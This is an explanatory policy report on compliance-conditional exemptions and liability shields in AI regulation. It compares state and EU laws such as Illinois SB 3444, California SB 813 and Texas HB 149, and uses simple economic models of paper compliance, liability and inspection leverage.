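# Exemptions for Firms That Meet a Standard: Designing and Judging Them in AI Regulation

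## What a compliance-conditional exemption is

A compliance-conditional exemption ("exemption" for short) is a rule that lifts a legal burden from a firm because the firm meets a stated standard. In 2026, the Illinois General Assembly considered a far-reaching one in the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444). Under the bill, the developer of a very large AI model would not be liable for certain catastrophes, such as a biological attack that killed 100 people with the model's help. To qualify, the developer would need to have published a safety protocol, followed it before release and published a summary of its test results. A developer that caused the harm intentionally or recklessly would not be protected.

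Lawmakers already use compliance-conditional exemptions in privacy, finance, product and workplace law. They often call them "safe harbours", provisions that spare a firm penalties or liability if its conduct meets certain conditions. Rules with that name vary widely in strength, so it helps to break each one into three parts. The *burden* is what the exemption lifts: liability, a penalty, prior approval, inspection, disclosure or a duplicate rule. The *condition* is the standard a firm must meet to get and keep the exemption. The *checker* is whoever decides whether the firm has met the condition, which can be the firm itself, an auditor it pays, a regulator or a court.

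In privacy, Workplace Privacy Report (2025) explained that Texas spares certain small businesses punitive damages after a data breach (burden) if they can show the court (checker) that they had created and followed a written cybersecurity programme (condition). In finance, the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, the state's general AI law, treats a federally insured bank as complying with the AI discrimination rule (burden) if it complies with all banking laws (condition). This leaves most of the checking to bank supervisors. For products, Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations?*, a survey for the Future of Privacy Forum, describes bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont that would protect AI developers from product liability suits (burden) if they test to industry best practice and send the state attorney general a data sheet on training data and known risks (condition). A court (checker) would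 judge whether the testing was good enough.

The checker is the part that drafters most easily leave out. SB 3444 doesn't provide for anyone to approve a protocol, so in practice the developer would judge its own work until a catastrophe led to a court case.

### Legal forms, from weakest to strongest

Meeting the same condition can benefit a firm a great deal or hardly at all, depending on the legal effect of meeting it. The forms this effect can take differ mainly in who has to prove what.

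At the weak end, compliance is one factor that a judge or regulator may weigh when deciding fault or setting a penalty. The claimant (or the state) still has to prove the whole case, and the firm offers its compliance as evidence. California's SB 813, which the governor signed in September 2026, takes this approach. In the enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the fact that someone audited an AI system to an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. That wording does not mention passing the audit, so a claimant could presumably use a bad audit just as a firm could use a good one.

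American courts mostly weigh compliance with industry standards already, without a statute. Fryc cites decisions in which judges accepted industry standards as evidence of reasonable care, and others in which compliance failed to show good faith because the manufacturer had resisted a safer design or kept quiet about a risk it knew of. A statute that makes compliance a factor therefore adds little in most states. It could matter more in the minority whose courts disregard industry standards in strict liability cases, where a claimant need not prove carelessness.

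Under a rebuttable presumption, once a firm proves that it met the condition, the court assumes, for example, that the firm took reasonable care, unless the other side shows with evidence that it did not. A Washington bill, HB 2157, would give such a presumption to deployers (firms that use AI systems in their business) whose risk management follows the AI framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the international standard ISO 42001 or something equally rigorous.

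A presumption of care can protect a firm less than it appears to. In an ordinary negligence suit, the claimant already has to prove carelessness, so the presumption partly restates the default. Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, a presumption normally requires the other side only to produce some contrary evidence, and the burden of persuading the court stays where it was. A drafter who wants the presumption to have a stronger effect has to write that into the provision.

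An affirmative defence requires more work from the firm but gives it more protection. The accused firm must raise the defence and prove it, and a successful defence defeats the claim even if the violation occurred. The claimant can dispute whether the firm met the condition, but evidence that the firm was careless in ways the condition doesn't cover no longer helps. Ohio gives firms with appropriate security controls an affirmative defence against tort claims over data breaches. *Texas Provides Small Businesses with Limited Immunity for Some Data Breaches*, a note by the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon, contrasts Ohio's defence with the Texas breach law, which it ranks as the weakest of the state versions. Texas's AI law also contains a defence, tied in part to NIST's framework.

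Deemed compliance means treating a firm as meeting one law because it meets another designated law or standard. In a dispute, the firm shows that it meets the other law, and a challenger has to prove a breach of it, often without the powers or expertise of the agency that enforces it. The Texas clause on banks works this way. So did an alternative route to the exemption in SB 3444, though more loosely. A developer with a broadly similar protocol of its own only had to *agree to be bound* by the EU's safety requirements for AI models, and the exemption did not depend on whether it then met them.

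The EU's own arrangement for those models removes a smaller burden. Kodama and Chen (2026) explain in *Frontier AI safety regulations* that a developer may sign a code of practice that spells out how to comply with the EU AI Act. A developer that declines, as Meta did, is still bound by the Act. It must demonstrate compliance by other adequate means, and may face more requests for information and for access to its models.

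The strongest form is the liability shield, which bars certain lawsuits against a firm that meets the condition. Once the firm has shown that it qualifies, courts do not consider whether it was careful, and an injured person can win only by proving that the shield does not apply. SB 3444 was a shield with one exception, for intentional or reckless harm, but it left unclear which side had to prove recklessness. That omission could decide the case if the claimant has no access to the developer's internal records.

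SB 813 has been at both ends of this range. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), the March 2025 version gave civil immunity for harm caused by any AI model certified by a private body that the attorney general had designated. That autumn, the bill's sponsor, Fathom, was still promoting an arrangement of this type, in which, as Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) describes it, companies would opt into outside certification in exchange for some protection from liability. The 2026 statute kept the outside verifiers but dropped almost all of the legal protection.

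### Rules that resemble exemptions

A size threshold also frees some firms from a burden, but it depends on a firm's size rather than its conduct. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, SB 53, applies to developers that have used at least 10^26 computing operations to train a model, with stricter duties for those that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Kodama and Chen give the EU's threshold as 10^25 operations. A firm below these thresholds avoids the burden without meeting any safety standard, and the only conduct rewarded is staying small. A law can combine a size threshold with a compliance-conditional exemption. SB 3444, for example, used the 10^26 figure (or $100 million in computing costs) to decide which developers could claim its shield.

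Unconditional carve-outs are easy to confuse with deemed compliance, and the Texas AI law has both in neighbouring clauses. A bank is exempt from the discrimination rule if it *complies with* banking law, whereas an insurer providing insurance services need only be *subject to* the statutes on unfair discrimination and unfair practices in insurance. An insurer that broke those statutes would still be exempt, so the carve-out gives it no new reason to follow them. The law also contains a rebuttable presumption that a person used reasonable care, which is unconditional too.

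Regulatory sandboxes are time-limited testing schemes. In Texas, a firm that wins approval from the state's Department of Information Resources and any other relevant agency may test an AI system for up to 36 months without a licence, while the state waives certain rules. The firm files a plan for handling adverse effects and reports every quarter. The state grants the waiver mainly to get information, and the waived rules apply again when the test ends. The distinction is not sharp, since approval can depend on a good mitigation plan, but a sandbox becomes a compliance-conditional exemption only if firms must meet a standard to keep the waiver.

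Protections for outside researchers are often called "safe harbours" too. They shield people who test someone else's model from lawsuits or loss of access, but give the model's developer no relief. A June 2026 federal draft bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would similarly protect auditors. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the bill would require large developers to undergo audits twice a year and give the liability shield to the organisations conducting them.

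### The question to test

An exemption is a trade, and it can go wrong even when every firm involved obeys the law. Any such rule should therefore be judged by whether the firms that take the exemption cause less expected harm than they would have without it. Expected harm is the sum of each possible harm's size multiplied by its probability.

Exempt firms should be compared with how the same firms would have acted without the exemption. Comparing them with other firms is easier but can mislead, because careful firms may be more likely to apply. Through this selection effect, exempt firms could look safer even if the exemption changed nothing.

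A condition can also fail because a firm meets its wording, usually with documents, without lowering the risk (paper compliance), or because the firm was already doing what it requires. Illinois's SB 3444 had the second problem. SB 53 already obliges large frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general models and earn the most from them, to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Those companies could have met much of the Illinois condition with a document they already had, and Illinois would have given up its residents' right to sue in return for very little new conduct. The condition might have changed the conduct of developers above the computing threshold but below the revenue line, since SB 53 does not oblige them to publish a framework.

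An exemption can also increase harm. If the threat of a lawsuit was making a firm careful, the exemption removes that pressure, and no one is safer unless the condition prevents at least as much harm as the threat did.

### Why lawmakers use exemptions for AI

One reason to reward firms for meeting a standard, rather than require them to meet it, is political. A legislature that cannot pass a mandate may still be able to pass a reward. Colorado's original AI Act required deployers to run a risk-management programme in line with NIST's framework or a similar one, and also gave firms that followed such a framework an affirmative defence. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) describes as a law on transparency, documentation and consumer rights. The replacement dropped the duty of care,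 the risk-programme requirement and the affirmative defences, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*.

It makes sense that the defences disappeared along with the duties, because a firm doesn't need a defence to a duty that no longer exists. This limits the political argument, since an exemption can replace a mandate only where firms already face another burden, such as ordinary liability for harm, that is heavy enough for them to want relief.

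Support for mandates on the most capable models has grown during 2026. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates the change in Washington to April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and its hacking abilities. That same month, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI was backing SB 3444 while Anthropic backed a rival bill. By mid-May, OpenAI had told the Illinois Senate that it did not support the liability safe harbour, according to testimony quoted in Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026), and both companies had endorsed a stricter bill, SB 315. The governor signed SB 315 on 6 July. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls it the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier models. It does not offer developers a liability shield in return.

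A further reason is that nobody has settled how to measure whether a model is safe. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that it was "not obvious what would be appropriate or effective today" as a testing standard, a passage reprinted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026). By June 2026, though, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for mandatory third-party testing. The software industry group BSA objected to SB 813 in August 2026 partly because it might favour particular methods and benchmarks too early. An exemption reduces this problem, since a firm that thinks the standard is wrong can ignore it and keep the burden. However, immature science also counts against exemptions. A poor test wastes money under either a mandate or an exemption, but the exemption also gives up a legal protection.

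Lawmakers also rely on firms because regulators lack expertise. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early may lock in rules that do not work and waiting leaves the public exposed, while the companies hold much of the technical knowledge. This is a good reason to have firms write down their practices, but a weaker reason to reward them with an exemption for doing so. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their practices and offers no exemption in return, and granting an exemption still requires a checker who can tell a good protocol from a bad one.

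### Instruments in December 2026

Few AI instruments currently contain an exemption in the full sense. Colorado no longer has one. Virginia's April 2026 law, which Fathom (2026) welcomed as the first to advance independent verification organisations, only directs a state commission to study them. Illinois's SB 3444 never left committee and went back to the Senate's Assignments Committee on 22 May (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). The other instruments in the table are enacted law.

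| Instrument | Burden | Condition | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas HB 149, defence | State civil penalties | Finding the violation through internal review while substantially following NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework | Court, in a case the attorney general brings |
| Texas HB 149, banks | AI discrimination rule | Compliance with all federal and state banking laws | Bank supervisors; a court if the state sues |
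| California SB 813 | Some of the weight of a lawsuit over AI harm | An audit to an identified standard | Paid auditor; the court decides what the audit is worth |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Separate proof of compliance; extra information requests | Adherence to an approved code of practice | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Liability for catastrophic harm | Published safety protocol and transparency report | Nobody in advance; a court after the harm |

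## Calculating when an exemption pays for safety

A drafter can roughly estimate whether an exemption is likely to lower expected harm. The estimate depends mainly on the cost of complying, the value of the exemption to the firm, the chance that the checker notices empty paperwork, and the share of any harm that the firm would otherwise pay for. Three small models show how these quantities interact. Their numbers are illustrative and could stand for millions of dollars.

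### Arbel's case for rewards

In *Catalytic Regulation*, Arbel (2026) makes the same political case for rewarding safe firms, adding that a tax credit doesn't require senators to argue for restricting American companies. But he thinks rewards would be useful even if mandates could pass, because so much about making AI models safe is still unknown. Scores on many safety benchmarks rise with a model's general ability, so a developer can present ordinary progress as progress on safety. Rewards would encourage the research that later mandates need, and the resulting practices could become the standard of "reasonable care" in negligence law.

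Arbel also expects rewards to affect what engineers do when no regulator is watching. He points to the nuclear industry, which set up its own body to instil safety norms after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, before regulators codified them. He thinks that AI companies already have factions that argue for safety, and that rewards would strengthen those factions.

He proposes tax credits for safety research, tax credits for customers who buy certified systems, advantages in government purchasing, and prizes. Most of these are payments or honours. He also proposes "streamlined regulatory compliance" for firms that lead on safety, which is the only exemption on his list that depends on meeting a standard. His claim that rewards have little downside fits tax credits better than exemptions, because exemptions also remove a legal protection.

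A simple model of the firm's choice suggests that Arbel is too optimistic about gaming. Arbel argues that AI companies already have every reason to invest in more capable models, so an elaborate scheme to divert a modest safety subsidy would be irrational, especially given the risk to their reputation.

### Real or paper compliance

Suppose a firm can meet a condition in two ways. Real compliance lowers the risk and costs *r*, while paper compliance costs a smaller amount, *p*. The exemption is worth *B* to the firm. The checker catches paper compliance with probability *q*, and a firm that is caught loses *B* and pays a penalty *F*. Suppose for now that the checker never accuses an honest firm.

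| Firm's choice | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| Do not seek the exemption | 0 |
| Real compliance | B − r |
| Paper compliance | (1 − q)B − qF − p |

The firm prefers real compliance to paper compliance when B − r is at least (1 − q)B − qF − p. Subtracting B from both sides and rearranging gives:

q(B + F) ≥ r − p

The left side is what a paper complier expects to lose through detection, and the right side is what it saves by faking compliance. The firm must also prefer honest compliance to staying out, which requires B ≥ r.

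If r = 10, p = 2 and B = 12, an honest firm gains 2, so it has a reason to apply, but faking compliance would save it 8. If a firm caught faking only loses the exemption (F = 0), 12q must reach 8 to deter faking, so the checker has to catch 67% of paper compliance. With a penalty of F = 20, 32q must reach 8, so catching 25% is enough.

Without any checking, a legislature that makes the exemption more generous because few firms apply will just attract more firms that comply on paper, since faking is better than real compliance by 8 however large B is. A little checking does not help much. If the checker catches 10% of paper compliance and there is no penalty, faking is a firm's best choice when B is between about 2.2 and 80, and real compliance becomes the better choice only above that range.

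Arbel's modest subsidy is a small B, and a small B doesn't prevent faking. In the example with 10% detection, a reward of 3 is enough to attract a paper complier but far too small to attract an honest firm. Damage to a company's reputation works like F, but it happens only if somebody discovers the faking, so it still depends on q. Faking can be as simple as relabeling research the company was going to do anyway.

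The cost r should include only what the firm spends because of the exemption. Large developers bound by California's SB 53 already had to do much of what Illinois's SB 3444 set as its condition, so r for that part was close to zero.

The wording of the condition affects q as much as the checker's diligence does. If a condition requires only a published protocol, a firm can meet it with an empty one, and no checker can take the exemption away. Past compliance records are a poor guide to q because, as Heyes (2000) notes in *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, a survey of research on enforcement, "compliant" is usually the default entry and means only that the agency has not shown a violation. He cites a 1979 estimate by the US General Accounting Office that only 3% of the sources classed as fully compliant with air pollution limits really were.

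Raising F is a limited substitute for checking, because statutes often cap penalties and a firm cannot pay more than it owns. High penalties can also deter honest firms when the checker makes mistakes. Suppose the checker wrongly accuses honest firms 10% of the time, with F still at 20. An honest firm then expects 0.9 × 12 − 0.1 × 20 − 10 = −1.2 and stays out. If q is 25%, a paper complier still expects 0.75 × 12 − 0.25 × 20 − 2 = 2, so the exemption attracts only the firms that the drafter wanted to exclude.

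Firms can also lower q themselves. Heyes describes plants that could add harmless "sanitized areas" so that an inspector who samples the site is less likely to find the illegal outlet. In his model, more frequent inspections encourage firms to become harder to inspect, while more thorough ones discourage it, which favours inspecting less often but more thoroughly. He also reports a model by Kambhu in which firms spend on lawyers to reduce their fines. A stricter standard can then make pollution worse, because lawyers become a better investment than clean-up.

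### Lifting liability

The second model concerns exemptions from liability. Consider a firm that can choose one of three levels of care.

| Care | Cost of care | Expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Middle | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| High | 7 | 3 | 10 |

The total is the cost to society, whoever bears it. A firm that would pay for all the harm faces the full total at each level, so it chooses high care. Suppose a legislature then grants a liability shield to any firm that reaches the middle level. Middle care would cost the firm 4 and high care 7, with no damages in either case, so it chooses middle care. The total cost rises from 10 to 12. The firm saves 6, while the people at risk, who would have been fully compensated, now bear an expected loss of 8.

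The result reverses if the firm expects to pay for only a quarter of the harm. Without the shield, no care costs the firm 5, middle care costs 4 + 2 = 6 and high care costs 7.75, so it takes no care and the total cost is 20. With the shield, middle care costs the firm only 4, so it takes middle care and the total cost falls to 12.

A firm might pay for only a quarter of the harm because its assets can't cover all of it and because it may not be sued successfully. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) formalizes both reasons. Let *h* be the size of the harm, *a* the firm's assets and *s* the chance that someone sues successfully. The most the firm can pay is the smaller of *h* and *a*, so it weighs the harm in its decisions as *s* × min(*h*, *a*). If its assets would cover half the harm and it expects a successful suit half the time, it takes account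 of a quarter of the harm.

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) identifies four factors that determine whether liability or regulation controls a risk better: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay in full for the harm it caused, whether it would be sued, and what each system costs to run. Firms' better knowledge of their own risks favors liability. Regulation has an advantage when firms could not pay in full or would escape suit, because a standard applies before anyone is hurt.

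A firm that is shielded from liability because it meets a standard faces only regulation, so a drafter needs to know when regulation alone works as well as regulation and liability together. In a numerical example from 1983, Shavell considered firms that could each cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. The regulator cannot tell which firms are the dangerous ones and has to set one standard for all. When firms have $80,000 in assets and a 90% chance of being sued, the best policy is to keep liability and require only $70 of spending on care. Most firms spend more than that because they could be sued. When firms have $60,000 in assets and a 50% chance of being sued, the best standard is $86.12, and no firm spends more than that. A legislature could drop liability without reducing care only in the second case.

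The same kind of calculation for the three-level example shows how narrow the useful range of a shield can be.

| Share of harm the firm expects to pay | Care without the shield | Care with a shield at the middle level | Change in total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 20% | None | None | None |
| 20% to 33% | None | Middle | 20 to 12 |
| 33% to 60% | Middle | Middle | None, but victims lose their claims |
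| Above 60% | High | Middle | 10 to 12 |

The top row shows why a liability shield may not work for AI catastrophes. Suppose that a developer with $5 billion in assets could cause $100 billion of damage. Even if a successful lawsuit were certain, the developer would weigh only 5% of the harm in its decisions. In the units of the example, the shield would save it 1, so it would not spend 4 on care to qualify. A firm that is too small to pay for a catastrophe has little reason to be careful or to want protection from liability. It might take more care in exchange for relief from a different burden, such as an approval process that delays its products.

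Large companies can be in the same position. Heyes cites evidence from Ringleb and Wiggins that US corporations moved their most environmentally risky activities into subsidiaries with few assets. A drafter therefore needs to consider the assets of the entity that could be sued, which may be much smaller than the parent company's.

If the condition is raised to high care, a firm that would pay for all the harm keeps taking high care, and the total stays at 10. But a firm that would pay for a quarter of the harm takes no care, because its expected bill of 5 is less than the 7 it would spend to qualify for the shield. No single condition suits both firms. A mandate to take at least middle care, with liability left in place, does at least as well as the middle-level shield in every row of the table. On these numbers, the argument for the shield depends on the legislature being unable to pass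 the mandate.

Another argument for shields is that they can lead firms to launch products they would otherwise keep off the market. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, consider courts that sometimes blame safe firms by mistake. Suppose the firm in the example has a product that would earn it 11 and be worth 30 to society, before the costs of care and harm. With accurate courts and full liability, the firm bears a cost of 10, launches the product and leaves society 20 better off. If mistaken judgments add 3 to its expected costs, it doesn't launch, and society gains nothing. With a shield at the middle level, the firm launches the product, and society's net gain is 18.

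Schwartzstein and Shleifer's model assumes that a regulator assesses the firm's risk before it operates and that the legislature cannot subsidise useful products. If the regulator never mistakes an unsafe firm for a safe one, a firm it finds safe should face no liability. If it sometimes does, the right level of damages depends on whether the unsafe firms' products would be worth having even without precautions. If they would not, damages should be low but not zero, so that some of those firms stay out of the market. Schwartzstein and Shleifer suggest that complete protection might make sense for vaccines but not for aeroplanes. To apply this argument to AI, a drafter would need evidence that the threat of mistaken liability judgments is keeping valuable systems off the market, and a regulator able to assess those systems.

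### Lighter inspection as a reward

Regulators can also reward firms with fewer inspections and lower fines. The theory behind this began as an attempt to explain why firms often complied with pollution rules even though penalties were rare and small. Heyes, citing the original study, reports that Connecticut authorities issued about 800 violation notices in an average year but imposed only 21 penalties, which averaged $221.

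Harrington (1988), in *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted*, explained the puzzle with a model in which the regulator keeps two groups of firms, here called trusted and watched. Inspectors visit trusted firms less often and fine them less. A trusted firm that they find violating moves to the watched group, and a watched firm that they find complying has a chance of moving back. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested the model with these numbers, among others:

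| | Trusted group | Watched group |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of inspection per period | 20% | 50% |
| Fine for a violation | 50 | 300 |
| After an inspection | Violators move to the watched group | 90% of compliant firms return to the trusted group |

Complying costs 200 per period in either group. In the watched group, the expected fine for a violation is 0.5 × 300 = 150. A firm that looked only one period ahead would therefore violate.

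A firm that looks further ahead also considers which group it will be in next. Suppose that it complies while watched, violates while trusted and counts a cost in the next period as 90% of the same cost now. Let *T* be its expected cost from now on if it is in the trusted group, and *W* the same if it is in the watched group. Each equals this period's cost plus 90% of the expected cost from the next period on:

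T = 0.2 × 50 + 0.9 × (0.2W + 0.8T)

W = 200 + 0.9 × (0.45T + 0.55W)

The 0.45 is the 50% chance of an inspection multiplied by the 90% chance that a compliant firm then returns to the trusted group. Solving the equations gives T ≈ 599 and W ≈ 877, so being trusted is worth about 277 to the firm. Complying for one period in the watched group costs 50 more than the expected fine, but it gives the firm a 45% chance of gaining 277 next period, which is worth about 0.9 × 0.45 × 277 = 112 now. The firm complies because 112 is more than 50. If it always violated, it would never leave the watched group, and its expected cost there would be 1,500.

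A firm's chance of regaining its exemption strongly affects whether it complies. If inspectors restore the exemption to only 10% of the compliant firms they visit, the prospect of regaining it is worth about 23, which is too little to stop the firm from violating.

The firm complies to earn trusted status but violates once it has it. A violation in the trusted group saves the firm 200 and costs it only about 60, made up of an expected fine of 10 and about 50 for the 20% risk of losing trusted status. Over time the firm is trusted in 69% of periods and complies only in the other 31%. This is still better than watching every firm equally closely, which would mean inspecting half of them each period and getting no compliance. With two groups, the regulator inspects about 29% of firms per period.

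To keep this firm compliant while trusted, the regulator would need an expected fine of at least 200 in the trusted group, 20 times the one in the example. The fine must be that high because a firm that complies in both groups pays 200 in either one, so in the model it gains nothing from being trusted and the threat of losing that status has no effect on it. Real inspections burden even honest firms, which gives them some reason to value trusted status, though possibly not much.

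Harrington's result also depends on what the regulator knows. Raymond (1999), in a reconsideration of *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, showed that the result does not necessarily hold when firms differ and the regulator doesn't know their compliance costs, as is normal with a new AI rule.

*Regulatory dealing* (Heyes and Rickman, 1999) offers another explanation of the puzzle, one that is close to an exemption. Suppose a firm faces two rules, each costing 15 to obey, and the largest possible fine is 10 per rule. The firm breaks both. If the agency agrees to overlook one violation as long as the firm obeys the other rule, the firm pays 15 instead of 20 in fines, so it accepts. But the same deal cuts compliance from two rules to one if the firm could obey each rule for less than 10. As with the liability shield, the concession helps when current law is too weak to change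 a firm's behavior, but does harm when the firm already complies.

#### Tests of the two-group model

Cason and Gangadharan had 114 students make repeated choices, for money, about whether to comply. With the numbers above, the model predicts that nobody in the watched group will violate, but the students violated 37% of the time. When the chance of return after a successful inspection was 10%, the model predicts that they will always violate, but they did so only 49% of the time. In the trusted group, the model predicts constant violation at the 90% return rate, and the students violated 89% of the time.

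The students responded in the predicted direction but much less sharply than the model implies. They were more likely to choose the better option when its advantage was larger. If firms behave similarly, many will still commit violations when the incentive only just passes the break-even point. The same applies to the paper-compliance model, where faking and honesty are equally profitable at a detection rate of 25%, so a drafter should aim well above that rate.

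Field evidence comes mainly from air pollution. Under the US Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) designates serious or repeat offenders as "high priority violators", who face more scrutiny and higher fines. A 2019 draft of *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer) describes a Texas refinery that was given this status in 2011 after a leak of benzene and other compounds. The fine for its next release was doubled. The refinery left the status in 2013, after investing twice in pollution control. The draft estimates that the status itself costs a plant as much as a fine of $10,900 per quarter, and an inspection as much as a fine of $8,200.

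The published version, *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020), estimated what would happen if the EPA stopped treating repeat offenders more harshly. Pollution damages would rise by 164% if total fines stayed the same, and fines would have to rise by 519% to keep damages the same. Escalation lets the regulator avoid fining plants that have not yet had time to fix a problem, while the prospect of high fines later still gives them a reason to fix it.

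These large effects come from a simulation. Blundell and colleagues used about seven years of records to infer how costly plants find fines, inspections and investments, then calculated how the plants would act under other rules. They also had to infer most investments from regulators' notes that a violation was resolved. An appendix compares these inferred investments with Texas records. At plants in both datasets, 45% of the inferred investments had a matching installation of pollution-control equipment within four quarters.

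The study is also better evidence for punishing a bad record than for rewarding a good one. Plants in good standing still faced regular inspections, and the EPA added scrutiny when they failed. An exemption that cuts inspections below the ordinary level makes it harder to discover that a firm has stopped complying. Penalty relief for firms that report their own violations could recover some of the lost information.

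### What the models leave out

All three models treat the risk as known. Shavell relaxed this assumption in an extension where the regulator knows something about the danger that firms do not. If firms underestimate the danger, liability leaves them less careful than they should be, and a higher standard can correct for it. With the most capable AI models, the developer and the regulator may both be missing the most important risk. This counts against a complete shield from liability, because a condition covers only the dangers its drafters thought of, and liability can give a developer a reason to look for others.

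The models also treat care as a single quantity, while a real developer divides its staff between testing, security and monitoring after release. Suppose a developer has five engineers testing before release and five watching for misuse afterwards, and an exemption depends only on published test results. Moving three engineers from monitoring to testing would help the firm qualify, but might well increase the risk. None of the calculations above would show any added risk, because real compliance with the condition would have gone up.

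The calculation also leaves out reputation, except as part of F. Arbel's main example is Volvo, which shared its three-point seat belt with competitors in 1959 and became known for safety. Three years earlier, Ford had promoted seat belts and gained no advantage over Chevrolet. Customers reward safety only if they care about it and can recognise it. A public certificate might help them recognise it, but it would also add to B for every firm that holds one, including those that complied only on paper. Arbel argues that prestige is hard to fake, which is plausible for a leaderboard of solved technical problems but less so for a certificate based on documents the firm wrote about itself.

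## Exemptions from liability

In the models above, a firm either has a liability shield or lacks one. In real provisions, whether anyone pays after a disaster can depend on a few words. A hypothetical case shows how much the AI designs differ.

A man uses an AI model to work out how to make a toxic gas, then kills 150 people with the gas. The model's developer had promised in its published safety protocol to test every new model for its ability to help with chemical weapons. The developer skipped the test for this model because its staff assumed the previous version's results still held.

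The killer is liable under every design but can't pay, so the families sue the developer. Without an exemption, they would normally have to prove that the developer was careless and that this caused the deaths. The skipped test is good evidence of carelessness, but it doesn't prove causation. For that, the families must also show that the test would have exposed the danger and that the developer would have acted on the result. The developer will also argue that it should not be liable for another person's crime. The families might therefore lose even without an exemption, and a fair comparison uses that uncertain claim as its baseline.

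The table gives the outcome under each design. It includes a 2025 proposal by Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, to protect developers that obtain a private safety certificate.

| Design | Fate | Is the developer liable to the families? |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado's 2024 defence | Repealed in May 2026 before it took effect | Ordinary law decides |
| Texas HB 149 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Ordinary law decides |
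| Illinois SB 3502, Maryland HB 712, Vermont H 792 | Stalled or died in committee | Ordinary law decides; the developer probably loses the bills' presumption |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Returned to the Assignments Committee in May 2026 | Possibly, but several clauses could restore the shield |
| Ball's proposal | Not enacted | No, if certified, unless skipping the test was reckless or grossly negligent |
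| California SB 813 | Signed on 9 September 2026 without the original immunity | Ordinary law decides; the court may weigh an audit |

### Relief from state penalties in Colorado and Texas

Colorado's 2024 AI Act dealt with discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring and lending. To use its affirmative defence, a firm had to prove that it had found and cured the violation through user feedback, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) or internal review. It also had to prove that it was following NIST's risk management framework, ISO 42001 or an equivalent. The defence applied only to claims brought by the attorney general, so it would not have affected the families' suit.

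No firm ever used it, because the Act was replaced before it took effect. Legislators had postponed its start to 30 June 2026, and the governor signed the replacement less than seven weeks before that date. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the attorney general had already agreed not to enforce the Act for the time being, after Elon Musk's company xAI challenged it in court.

The replacement, due to start on 1 January 2027, gives firms 60 days to cure a violation if the attorney general thinks a cure is possible. The attorney general can refuse this cure period to firms that broke the law knowingly or repeatedly, and the provision ends in 2030. A firm with no risk programme gets the same 60 days as a firm with an excellent one. Shook, Hardy & Bacon argues that losing the defences matters less than it appears, because the new duties are clearer. That seems right for duties such as sending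 a notice, where a firm can easily tell whether it has complied.

Many firms had probably built risk programmes for the June deadline, and the same law firm expects them to debate whether to keep the programmes. Their decisions would be useful evidence of how far the programmes depended on the law, but nobody appears to have collected that evidence.

The new law also limits developers' liability for discrimination when a customer uses a system outside its intended or documented purpose. This protects a developer from liability for other people's misuse, but it also gives the developer a reason to document a narrow set of purposes, even if it expects customers to use the system for others.

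#### What the Texas defence requires

Accounts of the Texas defence differ on whether following NIST's framework is enough. Fryc describes an affirmative defence for firms that comply with it. The text, section 552.105(e) of the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code*, is narrower. It protects a defendant that "discovers a violation" in one of four ways:

- feedback from a developer, deployer or other person who believes a violation has occurred
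- testing, including adversarial testing
- following guidelines set by state agencies
- an internal review process, if the defendant substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework.

The NIST framework appears only in the last item. Under the clause's text, following it is neither enough for a defence nor always necessary. A firm that follows the framework fully still has no defence under this clause if it never discovers its violation, and a firm whose testers found the problem has one even if it never read the NIST document. A court that read the clause as Fryc does would have to ignore the words about discovery.

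In other ways the clause is looser than Colorado's. Colorado required a firm to cure the violation, whereas the Texas defence requires only that the firm discover it. Read literally, it protects a firm that discovered a violation and let it continue. The clause also doesn't require the firm to discover the violation before the attorney general does. A drafter could close both gaps by requiring the firm to fix the violation within a set time and before it receives notice from the state.

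The defence is probably not worth much to most firms. They already have 60 days to cure a violation after the attorney general notifies them, and he cannot sue if they fix it and document the fix. A firm that leaves a curable violation uncured faces a penalty of $10,000 to $12,000. Uncurable violations cost $80,000 to $200,000 each, and continuing ones cost up to $40,000 a day.

Many of the law's prohibitions also apply only to intentional conduct, such as deploying a system "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate". A company probably couldn't discover its own intent through testing. The defence fits better where an employee acted without the company's knowledge, or where the duty doesn't depend on intent, such as the duty to tell patients that AI is part of their treatment.

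A separate clause protects a defendant if another person used its system in a prohibited way. This protection has no conditions, so it gives a developer no reason to make misuse harder.

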